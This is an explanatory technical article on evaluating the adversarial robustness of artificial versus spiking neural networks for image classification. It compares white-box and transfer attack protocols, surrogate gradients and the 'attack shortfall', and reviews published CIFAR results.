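# White-box and transfer attacks in robustness comparisons of artificial and spiking neural networks

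## Artificial networks, spiking networks and the two kinds of attack

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause an error. Most research on it concerns artificial neural networks (ANNs), whose neurons pass on continuous numbers. In a spiking neural network (SNN), neurons exchange binary pulses, or spikes, over a series of time steps, as neurons in the brain do. Spiking saves energy on suitable hardware, and researchers have also asked whether it makes a network harder to fool. They compare ANNs and SNNs either by attacking each network through its own gradients or by giving both the same images, perturbed using another network. These two methods have sometimes ranked the same networks in opposite order.

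### Adversarial examples and their size

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one score for each class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start their definition of an adversarial example from an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Another image $z$ is adversarial if

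$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $g_k$ is the score of class $k$, $d$ measures the distance between two images and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance. The last condition keeps $z$ a valid image.

The usual distance in this field is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value. Most digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to bring the values between 0 and 1. A limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker raise or lower every value at once by up to eight levels, within the range 0 to 255. A value of 3, for example, can end up anywhere from 0 to 11. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an attacker can change 3,072 values.

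That number largely explains why such faint changes work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a neuron that takes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$ even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about 0.96, easily enough to change a neuron's output.

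Two measures describe an attack's effect. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, and it depends on whether inputs that the network already misclassified are counted. For example, if a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack turns 600 of those 900 into errors while the other 100 stay wrong, robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 67% on the images that the network first classified correctly and 70% on all images. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) avoid this ambiguity in *Attacking the Spike* by attacking only images that the network initially classifies correctly.

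Both figures depend on the attack as much as on the network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst perturbation within the limit. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes any network look more robust than it is.

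### Three attacks that follow the gradient

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the scores for input $x$ move away from the correct label $y$. In training, the standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the derivative with respect to each pixel value, $\nabla_x L$, then changes the image to increase the loss.

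The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Only the sign of the slope matters, so a pixel value with a tiny slope changes as much as one with a steep slope, and a value whose slope is exactly zero does not change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

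$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and into the valid range. Many versions start from a random point within the limit instead of the clean image. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Its small convolutional ANN classified 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. FGSM reduced that accuracy to 10.4%, and PGD reduced it to 1.8%.

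How close PGD comes to the worst case is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But their networks were ordinary differentiable ANNs, so the results provide little evidence about networks whose gradients are themselves estimates.

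PGD can also fail on ANNs if the tester sets it up badly. Croce and Hein traced many failures to its fixed step size, which does not adapt to the number of iterations left or to whether the loss is still rising. Their Auto-PGD starts with a large step of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at set points, which become more frequent as the run goes on (for example, after 22, 41 and 57 iterations in a run of 100). It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. A momentum term carries part of the previous update into the next. The tester chooses only the number of iterations.

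Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 ANNs. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual one in training, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, which look robust because their gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples nearby. Cross-entropy can itself cause this problem, because its gradient rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident. Croce and Hein therefore also offer a loss built from ratios of score differences, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. Recent work on SNNs, such as *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses PGD and Auto-PGD as the standard tests.

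### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A typical neuron in an ANN computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The most common spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, starts from the same weighted sum but adds it to a running store, the membrane potential. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write the update as

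$$U[t] = \beta U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta S[t-1],$$

$$S[t] = 1 \ \text{if}\ U[t] > \theta, \ \text{otherwise}\ 0.$$

$U[t]$ is the membrane potential at time step $t$, $WX[t]$ is the weighted input, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The output $S[t]$ is either a spike or nothing. The leak factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old potential carries over to the next step. With $\beta = 1$ nothing leaks, and the neuron is a plain integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. The last term of the update, the reset, subtracts the threshold after a spike.

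Take a neuron with $\beta = 0.5$, $\theta = 1$, a potential of zero at the start and a constant weighted input of 0.7.

| Time step | Left after the leak | Input | Reset | Potential $U[t]$ | Spike $S[t]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1125 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0 |

The input at each step is below the threshold, so the neuron fires only after accumulating enough of it. Without the leak, the same input would produce spikes at steps 2 and 3. Some models use a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero after a spike instead of subtracting the threshold. With a hard reset, this neuron would fire at steps 2 and 4. An SNN consists of layers of such neurons. Its answer is usually the class whose output neuron has fired most often, or has built up the largest potential, by the last time step.

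### Why an attack needs a surrogate gradient

Small changes to this neuron's input usually leave its output unchanged, but some change it abruptly. Any constant weighted input above two thirds and up to 0.8 gives the same four outputs, 0, 1, 0, 0. At 0.66, the potential at step 2 reaches only 0.99, so the neuron spikes at step 3 instead.

The threshold rule by itself is a step function of the potential, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the function jumps and has no derivative (some authors write it as infinite). Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so zeros at the spiking neurons make the gradient at the input zero. FGSM would then compute the sign of zero for every pixel and return the clean image, and a careless tester would record the SNN's clean accuracy as its robust accuracy.

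The usual remedy comes from training, where the same zeros would stop the network from learning. The forward pass keeps the true step function, so the neurons still emit binary spikes. In the backward pass, a smooth function with a bump around the threshold takes the place of the missing derivative. This is the surrogate gradient. In *Learning While Inferring* (2026), for example, it is the derivative of an arctangent curve,

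$$\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]},$$

where $x$ is the distance of the potential from the threshold and $\alpha$, set to 2, controls how narrow the bump is (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with PGD's step size). For the neuron in the table it gives 0.53, 0.98, 0.14 and 0.74 at the four steps. The second value is the highest because the potential was then only 0.05 above the threshold. Other shapes are in use as well, and the choice matters a good deal more to an attacker than it does in training.

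*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) gives surrogate gradients a theoretical basis in one case. If a single neuron fires at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with its potential, then a surrogate of matching shape is the exact derivative of the neuron's average output. This exact match does not hold for most SNNs, which are deterministic and have several layers.

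Gygax and Zenke tested how far off the estimate can be with a tiny network of steep sigmoids, smooth curves that resemble steps but have a true gradient for comparison. One neuron feeds two others, which push the output in opposite directions. With the steep sigmoids, the second of these two is nearly saturated, so the first dominates and the true slope is positive. The surrogate, a flatter sigmoid, restores the second neuron's influence and makes the estimated slope negative. This slope is for a weight, but the weight and the input enter the network only as a product, so swapping their values gives an input slope whose estimate also has the wrong sign. An FGSM attack that used this estimate would push the input in the wrong direction.

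Gygax and Zenke also integrated the surrogate gradient along a closed loop in weight space. For the gradient of any real function, this integral must be zero, because the function has the same value at the start and end of the loop, but they found that it was not. A surrogate gradient is therefore not the exact gradient of some hidden, smoother loss either. If the same is true over inputs, which seems likely, PGD on an SNN does not follow the gradient of any well-defined function, although it may still find plenty of adversarial examples.

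### Training routes and input encodings

There are two main ways to build a working SNN. The first is to train an ANN and convert it. The SNN keeps the ANN's weights, and its firing rates replace the ANN's ReLU outputs. IF neurons suit this well. Without its leak, the neuron in the table would fire in 70% of time steps in the long run, which matches the 0.7 that a ReLU returns for an input of 0.7. Sharmin and colleagues set the thresholds one layer at a time, to the largest weighted input that the layer received on training data. Firing rates need many time steps to settle, and Sharmin and colleagues ran their converted SNNs for 2,500.

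The other route is backpropagation through time, which produces a directly trained SNN. The programmer unrolls the SNN into one copy per time step, runs the chain rule back through all the copies with a surrogate gradient, and adds up the results for each weight. Sharmin and colleagues combined the two routes. They started from converted weights, trained for another 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and needed only 100 or 200 time steps. Such an SNN starts from an ANN's weights, which is relevant when testing it with perturbations from an ANN.

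An image has no time dimension, so the tester must also decide how to present it over the time steps. Direct encoding feeds the unchanged pixel values at every step to the first layer, which produces the spikes. Xu and colleagues used it in all their experiments. Poisson encoding draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value at every step, and emits a spike if the pixel value is larger than that number. A value of 0.7 then produces spikes in about 70 of 100 steps, and an attack that raises it by 8/255 adds about three spikes. The same image gives a different spike train each time, so the SNN's answer can vary between runs.

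### The two protocols

Both comparisons begin with a trained ANN, a trained SNN, a set of test images and a limit $\epsilon$. The white-box protocol, in which the attacker can see inside each network, goes as follows:

1. Compute the ANN's input gradients from its own parameters and craft a perturbation for each image, with PGD for instance.
2. Do the same for the SNN, with a stated gradient estimator. This is the whole rule by which the attack obtains the input gradient, including the surrogate gradient and the treatment of time.
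3. Feed each network the images crafted on it, and record its robust accuracy.

In the transfer protocol, the perturbations come from a source model and the networks under test are the target models:

1. Choose a source model, usually a third network trained on the same task.
2. Craft one perturbation for each image on the source model.
3. Feed the perturbed images, unchanged, to the ANN and the SNN, and record the robust accuracy of each.

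Many papers call a transfer attack a black-box attack, since the attacker needs no access to the target's internals. It works because an image that fools one network often fools others with a different architecture. Adversarial examples usually fool the target less often than the network they were crafted on. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples crafted on itself, but 40.9% of those crafted on a similar network trained with adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues count an example as transferred only if the target classifies the clean image correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. They choose test images that both the source and target networks classify correctly, so that ordinary errors aren't counted.

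Neither protocol treats an ANN and an SNN quite alike, which makes the two hard to compare. The ANN's gradient is exact, apart from rounding and the kink in the ReLU, while the SNN's is an estimate that can point the wrong way. If white-box PGD leaves the ANN at 30% accuracy and the SNN at 40%, the SNN may be harder to fool, or the attack on it may have been worse. Crafting the perturbations on a separate ANN avoids using the SNN's gradient, but that source probably has more in common with the ANN target, including its ReLUs, and its perturbations may transfer better to the ANN for that reason alone. Using an SNN as the source could favor the ANN instead, and it again requires an estimated gradient.

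## What each protocol measures and why the two can disagree

In an early comparison of large ANNs and SNNs, a group at Purdue University got opposite rankings from the two protocols. A year later, the group repeated the comparison with other networks and a better attack on the SNNs, and got a different pattern. Results can vary like this because every measured robust accuracy is the true value plus an error, and the size of the error depends on both the attack and the network.

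### The 2019 experiments

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compares three versions of VGG-9, a convolutional network with nine layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The ANN classified 89.5% of clean images correctly. A converted SNN run for 2,000 time steps reached 85.6%, and a directly trained SNN with 70 time steps reached 87.1%.

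The group reported the loss in accuracy, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. Under white-box FGSM with a limit of 8/255, the ANN lost 27.8 points, the converted SNN 43.5 and the directly trained SNN 35.5, leaving robust accuracies of 61.7%, 42.1% and 51.6%. The ANN also lost the least accuracy under two variants of FGSM, one that starts with a random step and one that takes several smaller steps.

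For the transfer attacks, the group trained a second copy of each network (a converted SNN, a directly trained SNN and an ANN) from a different random starting point. The group then crafted images on each copy and used the same images to attack all three original networks. This time the SNNs lost less accuracy than the ANN, even on images crafted on the ANN copy, which did the least damage to every target.

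White-box attacks did not always favor the ANN, however. A targeted attack pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class instead of just away from the right one. When the group ran the several-step attack in this form, with a wrong class picked at random, both SNNs lost less accuracy than the ANN. Only the attacker's loss function had changed, while the networks, the test images and the definition of an error stayed the same. At least one of the two white-box rankings must therefore be partly a result of the attack.

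Sharmin and colleagues explained the reversal in two parts. First, they argued that SNNs produce stronger adversarial examples than ANNs, so each SNN faced a harder attack than the ANN did in the white-box test. Their transfer results support this, since images from the SNN sources did far more damage to all three targets. For example, in the targeted attack on the directly trained SNN, raising the limit from 8/255 to 64/255 increased the loss from 6 to 22 points with an ANN source, but from 6 to 50 points with an SNN source. Second, they suggested that the random spike timing in an SNN resists perturbations once all networks face the same images. They did not test this conjecture by removing the randomness.

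The first part of the explanation runs into a difficulty, because no SNN took part in computing the gradients. The group had no method for backpropagating to the input of an SNN, so it used a stand-in:

1. Build an ANN with the same layers as the SNN and ReLU neurons.
2. Overwrite its weights with those of the trained SNN, rescaled in the case of the converted SNN.
3. Turn each image into Poisson spikes and average them over time, which gives a slightly noisy copy of the image.
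4. Run the attack on the ANN with this copy as input.

The "white-box" attack on each SNN was therefore a transfer attack from an ANN with the same weights. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, call this a conversion-based attack and consider it inefficient because a ReLU only approximates the behavior of a spiking neuron. Shared weights do not guarantee that a transfer attack will succeed. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe an image classifier with a denoising network in front of it. Its developers had also reported a "white-box" evaluation that was actually a transfer attack, in this case from the classifier without the denoiser. The defended classifier kept 75% accuracy in that test, but accuracy fell to 0% when Uesato and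 colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together with the same perturbation limit of 2/255.

A stronger attack on the SNNs could only have lowered their figures of 42.1% and 51.6%, so the stand-in does not explain why they did worse than the ANN. But the attack on the ANN may have been weak too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises against using FGSM as the only attack, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test. An ordinary ANN that keeps 61.7% under FGSM at 8/255 is also unusual. In the group's next study, a smaller ANN kept 10.4% at nominally the same limit, although the earlier study's images had been rescaled, so the two limits may not be equivalent.

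The stand-in also weakens the claim that SNNs produce stronger attacks. For a converted SNN, the stand-in is nearly an ordinary ANN, since the weights came from one. If images crafted on it did more damage, spikes cannot be the direct cause. One possible cause is the rescaled weights, which change the confidence of the stand-in's predictions and therefore the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

### The 2020 experiments

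In 2020 Sharmin and colleagues compared ANNs and SNNs using VGG5 and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and VGG11 on CIFAR-100. This time they backpropagated through the SNN itself with a surrogate gradient, so these were true white-box attacks. For each architecture, the transfer attacks came from one separately trained ANN with the same layers as the target. All attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the accuracy of the directly trained SNN, which started from converted weights, minus that of the ANN.

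| Architecture | Test | ANN | Converted SNN | Directly trained SNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5 | No attack | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | −0.7 |
| | White-box FGSM | 10.4 | 7.7 | 15.0 | +4.6 |
| | White-box PGD | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | +2.0 |
| | Transfer FGSM | 18.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 | +2.6 |
| | Transfer PGD | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 | +6.7 |
| ResNet20 | No attack | 88.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 | −1.9 |
| | White-box FGSM | 28.9 | 28.8 | 31.3 | +2.4 |
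| | White-box PGD | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 | +3.0 |
| | Transfer FGSM | 56.7 | 56.8 | 56.8 | +0.1 |
| | Transfer PGD | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 | +5.0 |
| VGG11 | No attack | 67.1 | 66.8 | 64.4 | −2.7 |
| | White-box FGSM | 17.1 | 10.5 | 15.5 | −1.6 |
| | White-box PGD | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 | −2.2 |
| | Transfer FGSM | 21.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 | +0.2 |
| | Transfer PGD | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | +0.9 |

The directly trained SNN did better than the ANN in all six transfer tests. Two of these leads are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, or 10 and 20 out of 10,000 test images, which is too few to be meaningful because Poisson encoding makes the SNN's answers vary between runs. The leads under PGD on CIFAR-10 are more substantial, at 6.7 and 5.0 points. The converted SNN stayed within 0.4 points of the ANN in every transfer test, so it no longer had the advantage that converted SNNs had shown in 2019. Sharmin and colleagues attribute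 the difference between the two SNNs to the directly trained one having a leak and using fewer time steps.

Under white-box attacks, the directly trained SNN led on both CIFAR-10 architectures, while the ANN led on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result depends on the measure. PGD lowered the accuracy of the VGG11 ANN by 58.6 points and that of the directly trained SNN by 58.1, and FGSM lowered them by 50.0 and 48.9. The SNN was therefore slightly more robust by loss in accuracy, the measure used in 2019, but the ANN had higher robust accuracy because it started 2.7 points higher.

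None of these networks was robust in absolute terms. White-box PGD left both CIFAR-10 SNNs with less than 5% accuracy. More recently, Wang and colleagues measured 5.92% accuracy for an undefended VGG-11 SNN on CIFAR-100 under FGSM alone. That is well below the 15.5% in the table, though they trained their network differently.

Sharmin and colleagues gave more weight to the transfer results. They reasoned that white-box attacks differ in strength between ANNs and SNNs because the networks work so differently, whereas in the transfer test all the networks are "attacked by identical adversarial inputs". They therefore concluded that the directly trained SNN is inherently more robust, at least for these architectures and gradient-based attacks.

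They then measured attack strength with VGG5 networks, using each kind of network in turn as the source of the attack. The next table gives the target's accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target | FGSM, ANN source | FGSM, converted source | FGSM, directly trained source | PGD, ANN source | PGD, converted source | PGD, directly trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
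| ANN | 18.9 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 4.7 | 31.7 | 13.8 |
| Converted SNN | 19.2 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 11.6 | 32.4 | 14.3 |
| Directly trained SNN | 21.5 | 38.8 | 32.9 | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.0 |

Images from the ANN source did the most damage to every target. This reverses the 2019 finding and removes the main support for the idea that SNNs naturally produce stronger attacks. The result may have changed because the gradients now came from a different procedure. The strength of an SNN's adversarial examples seems to depend heavily on how the tester computes them.

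The directly trained SNN still beat the ANN with all three sources, including a second directly trained SNN. This is better evidence for a real transfer advantage than the single-source results. The advantage ranged from 1.6 points (FGSM from the directly trained source) to 11.9 points (PGD from the converted source).

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The paper states that the directly trained SNN had the highest accuracy on both ANN-crafted and SNN-crafted images, but under PGD from the ANN source the converted SNN did better, with 11.6% against 9.7%. The three PGD figures for the ANN source also differ from the 9.3%, 9.6% and 16.0% in the main results, although the setting appears to be the same, and the paper does not explain why. With the converted SNN as the source, PGD left the directly trained SNN with 43.6% accuracy, while a single FGSM step left it with 38.8%. More steps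 should normally make an attack stronger. In a transfer attack they can make it weaker by fitting the perturbation too closely to the source model, but a misleading gradient estimate would have the same effect.

### The attack shortfall

Suppose a tester could try every possible perturbation within the limit. The share of test images that a network classifies correctly under all of them is its true robust accuracy, $R$. Computing $R$ is intractable for networks of useful size, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so testers run an attack and measure the accuracy $A$ that remains, which is an upper bound on $R$. The gap is the attack shortfall:

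$$S = A - R \ge 0.$$

Uesato and colleagues introduced this quantity as a model's "obscurity to an adversary". They defined it in terms of risk, as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves. Their definition gives the same number if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

Applying the definition to an ANN and an SNN and subtracting gives

$$A_{\text{SNN}} - A_{\text{ANN}} = (R_{\text{SNN}} - R_{\text{ANN}}) + (S_{\text{SNN}} - S_{\text{ANN}}).$$

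The measured difference is the true difference plus the difference between the shortfalls. If the shortfalls are equal, they cancel, and even a weak attack gives the right difference. If one network has a larger shortfall, it looks more robust relative to the other than it is. The ranking reverses when that network is the less robust one and the difference between the shortfalls is larger than the true difference. This applies to both protocols because the derivation does not depend on where the perturbation came from.

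The 2020 results for VGG11 show this effect. The true robust accuracies are unknown, but white-box PGD was the stronger attack, so it can serve as a reference. Accuracy was higher under transfer PGD than under white-box PGD by 7.1 points for the ANN and 10.2 points for the directly trained SNN. The transfer attack therefore overstated each network's robust accuracy by at least that much. Because the gap was 3.1 points larger for the SNN, its 2.2-point deficit under white-box PGD became a 0.9-point lead under transfer PGD. On VGG5, the SNN led by 6.7 points under transfer PGD, and 4.7 of those points came from the same difference in gaps.

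Because true robust accuracy cannot be negative, the measurements also limit the true difference:

$$-A_{\text{ANN}} \le R_{\text{SNN}} - R_{\text{ANN}} \le A_{\text{SNN}}.$$

White-box PGD on VGG5 reduced accuracy to 1.8% for the ANN and 3.8% for the directly trained SNN. The true difference (SNN minus ANN) is therefore between −1.8 and +3.8 points, so any advantage either network has at this perturbation limit is small. Transfer FGSM on ResNet20 reduced accuracy to 56.7% and 56.8%, but these nearly equal results are compatible with a true difference of more than 50 points in either direction. A strong attack can narrow the range of possible differences even when its shortfall from the strongest possible attack is unknown.

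Attacks alone cannot prove that either network is more robust, because they give only an upper bound on each network's robust accuracy, and the true difference could be zero. Proof requires a lower bound on one network's robust accuracy that exceeds the other's measured accuracy under attack. Certified methods provide lower bounds by proving that no perturbation within the limit changes the network's answer on a given image. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for defended networks, excludes certified methods because their bounds often severely underestimate robustness, especially for networks trained without certification.

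### Where the shortfall comes from

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the evaluation error into three components. One arises because the limit $\epsilon$ excludes some changes that people would not notice, such as a slight rotation. The other two are due to the attacker's loss function and the search, and their sum is the attack shortfall. The shortfall excludes the first component because it compares attacks within the same limit.

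The choice of loss function can affect whether an attack succeeds, because the attacker wants a wrong answer but maximizes a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy. In a problem with three classes, one perturbation might leave the correct class with a probability of 0.34 and give the others 0.33 each. The answer is still right, although the cross-entropy loss is 1.08. Another perturbation might give the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.55 and 0, which makes the answer wrong at a lower loss of 0.80. An attack that maximized the loss perfectly would produce the first perturbation and fail. Xia and colleagues found similar cases in a VGG-16 ANN trained to resist attacks. Some failed PGD runs raised the loss as much as successful ones but spread the probability over several wrong classes. The reversal under the targeted attack in 2019 could have a similar cause.

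The main difference between ANNs and SNNs is usually the search error. In a white-box attack on an SNN, this error includes every step taken in a wrong direction because of the surrogate gradient. Lin and Sengupta give an extreme case with SNNs trained by sending error signals back through fixed random matrices. These networks looked robust when the attack used the same matrices to compute its gradients. Lin and Sengupta then copied the weights into an identical SNN with ordinary backpropagation and used it to craft much stronger attacks. The forward computation was the same in both cases, so the earlier robustness was largely due to the weakness of the first attack.

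In a transfer attack, the search error comes from the mismatch between the source and target networks. The attack searches only the source, so even a perfect search can miss the target's weaknesses. How much it misses depends on how similar the two networks are. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* gives an example of a close match.

In these 2023 experiments, an SNN converted from an ordinary ANN kept 0.74% accuracy under white-box FGSM at 8/255. It kept 6.87%, about six points more, when the adversarial images came from another SNN converted in the same way from a different random seed. In the Purdue group's ResNet20 tests, where the source was an ANN, accuracy was at least 40 points higher under transfer PGD than under the white-box attack.

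Even when the cause of a good result is known, it can be hard to tell whether the network is robust or the attack was weak. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one type of undefended spiking residual network withstood attacks about as well as several specialized defenses. The paper attributes this to sparse input gradients, which are zero for many pixels. If the network's output does not respond to those pixels, the robustness is genuine. But a gradient estimator that wrongly returns zeros would also weaken the attack and produce the same result.

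### How a ranking reverses

Uesato and colleagues document a reversal between two defended ANNs on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, kept 75% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, a transferred FGSM. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 47% under PGD, which made PixelDefend appear 28 points better. PixelDefend's cleaning procedure makes gradients vanish, so Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a method that estimates slopes from small random changes to the image. Its accuracy fell to 10%. The same method left the adversarially trained network with 51%, more than PGD had, and succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Measured by each network's lowest accuracy, PixelDefend was 37 points worse.

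In a comparison of an ANN and an SNN, the two protocols can err in opposite directions. The invented numbers below show how. In this example, the ANN is truly more robust by four points, the white-box attack on the SNN uses a poor gradient estimate, and the transfer source is a third network.

| Invented example | ANN | SNN | SNN minus ANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 22% | 18% | −4 |
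| White-box shortfall | 2 | 13 | +11 |
| Measured, white-box | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| Transfer shortfall | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Measured, transfer | 52% | 46% | −6 |

The white-box test ranks the SNN first and the transfer test ranks the ANN first. The transfer test happens to be right here because its shortfalls, though much larger, are nearly equal for the two networks. If a better gradient estimate cut the SNN's white-box shortfall from 13 to 3 points, the white-box results would be 24% for the ANN and 21% for the SNN, and both protocols would rank the ANN first. But a transfer source that resembled the ANN more closely could reduce the ANN's shortfall from 30 to 18 points. The transfer results would then be 40% for the ANN and 46% for the SNN, which is the wrong order. A tester has only the measured accuracies and cannot tell from them which protocol's ranking is correct.

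### What each protocol can answer, and what makes it fair

The white-box protocol aims to measure how often a network stays correct in the worst case, when an attacker knows everything about it and uses the best perturbation within the limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense implies robustness to attackers who know less, while the reverse does not hold. When the protocol is used to compare two networks, the weaker of the two attacks limits how reliable the comparison is.

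Fairness under this protocol means attacking each network as well as possible, to bring both shortfalls close to zero. The test images, the limit and the definition of an error must be the same for both networks, but the attacks can differ. Seven steps of PGD may be enough for an ANN and far too few for an SNN with a noisy gradient, so using the same number of steps on both can favor the SNN. Testers also shouldn't cap computing time to make the attacks equal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that two networks are equally robust if attacks on them are equally successful, even if one attack takes ten seconds and the other takes one.

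Transferred images also help answer the worst-case question, because they lie within the same limit and a fully informed attacker could use them too. Carlini and colleagues consider it unhelpful to report that different networks win under different attacks. They recommend counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose the invented example has 1,000 test images. The SNN classifies 310 of them correctly under the white-box attack but gets 60 of those wrong under the transfer attack, which leaves 250, or 25%. The ANN goes from 240 to 230, or 23%. The SNN's apparent lead shrinks from seven percentage points to two, and the tester learns that the white-box attack on the SNN missed many perturbations that would have fooled it.

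On its own, the transfer protocol measures only how accurate each network is on a particular set of perturbed images. This measurement has no attack shortfall, though it is still subject to the usual sampling error and the randomness of Poisson encoding. It can help show, for instance, whether replacing an ANN with an SNN would weaken attacks that others have already built against ANNs. It is much less informative about an attacker who adapts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a convincing security test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the network. An attacker with that access would not have to rely on images perturbed to fool another network.

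A fair transfer test gives both targets the same images, as Sharmin and colleagues did in 2020. But those images are more dangerous to the network that more closely resembles their source. If the question is specifically about ANN-crafted attacks, using only an ANN source is appropriate. Showing that SNNs resist transfer attacks in general requires several sources, including both ANNs and SNNs. The 2020 tests partly meet this requirement with three VGG5 sources, but they support a claim about transferred images, and the white-box results for VGG11 show why that claim should not be extended to inherent robustness.

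## Matching the two networks before the attack

Even a perfect attack would only measure the difference in robustness between two particular trained networks, which may differ in much more than spiking. One may have been trained for longer, with a different optimizer, or from better initial weights. Such differences can change robust accuracy by several points, as much as the gaps between ANNs and SNNs in the 2020 Purdue tests. To attribute a gap to spiking, a tester has to make everything else equal where possible and measure the effect of any differences that must remain.

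### Layers, pooling and normalization

Both networks can use the same training images and augmentation, and their layers can match in number, size and wiring. They then have almost the same number of parameters, although an SNN may add a few, such as a trainable threshold for each layer.

Where a shortcut is added can affect a network's robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* compares two spiking versions of the residual network, in which shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers. Spiking-ResNet adds the shortcut before the block's last spiking neurons, and SEW-ResNet adds it after them. Without any defense, SEW-ResNets held up well under attack, but deeper Spiking-ResNets did not show comparable robustness. A tester who compared an ANN with only one of these designs could easily mistake an effect of the shortcut's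 position for an effect of spiking.

Some ANN components, such as max pooling, behave differently when their inputs are spikes. Suppose four neurons in a pooling window each fire once every four time steps, all at different steps. Max pooling at each step outputs a spike every time, a firing rate of 1. In the matching ANN, the four activations are all 0.25, so max pooling outputs 0.25. Average pooling gives 0.25 in both networks, and Sharmin and colleagues used it in their 2020 VGG networks.

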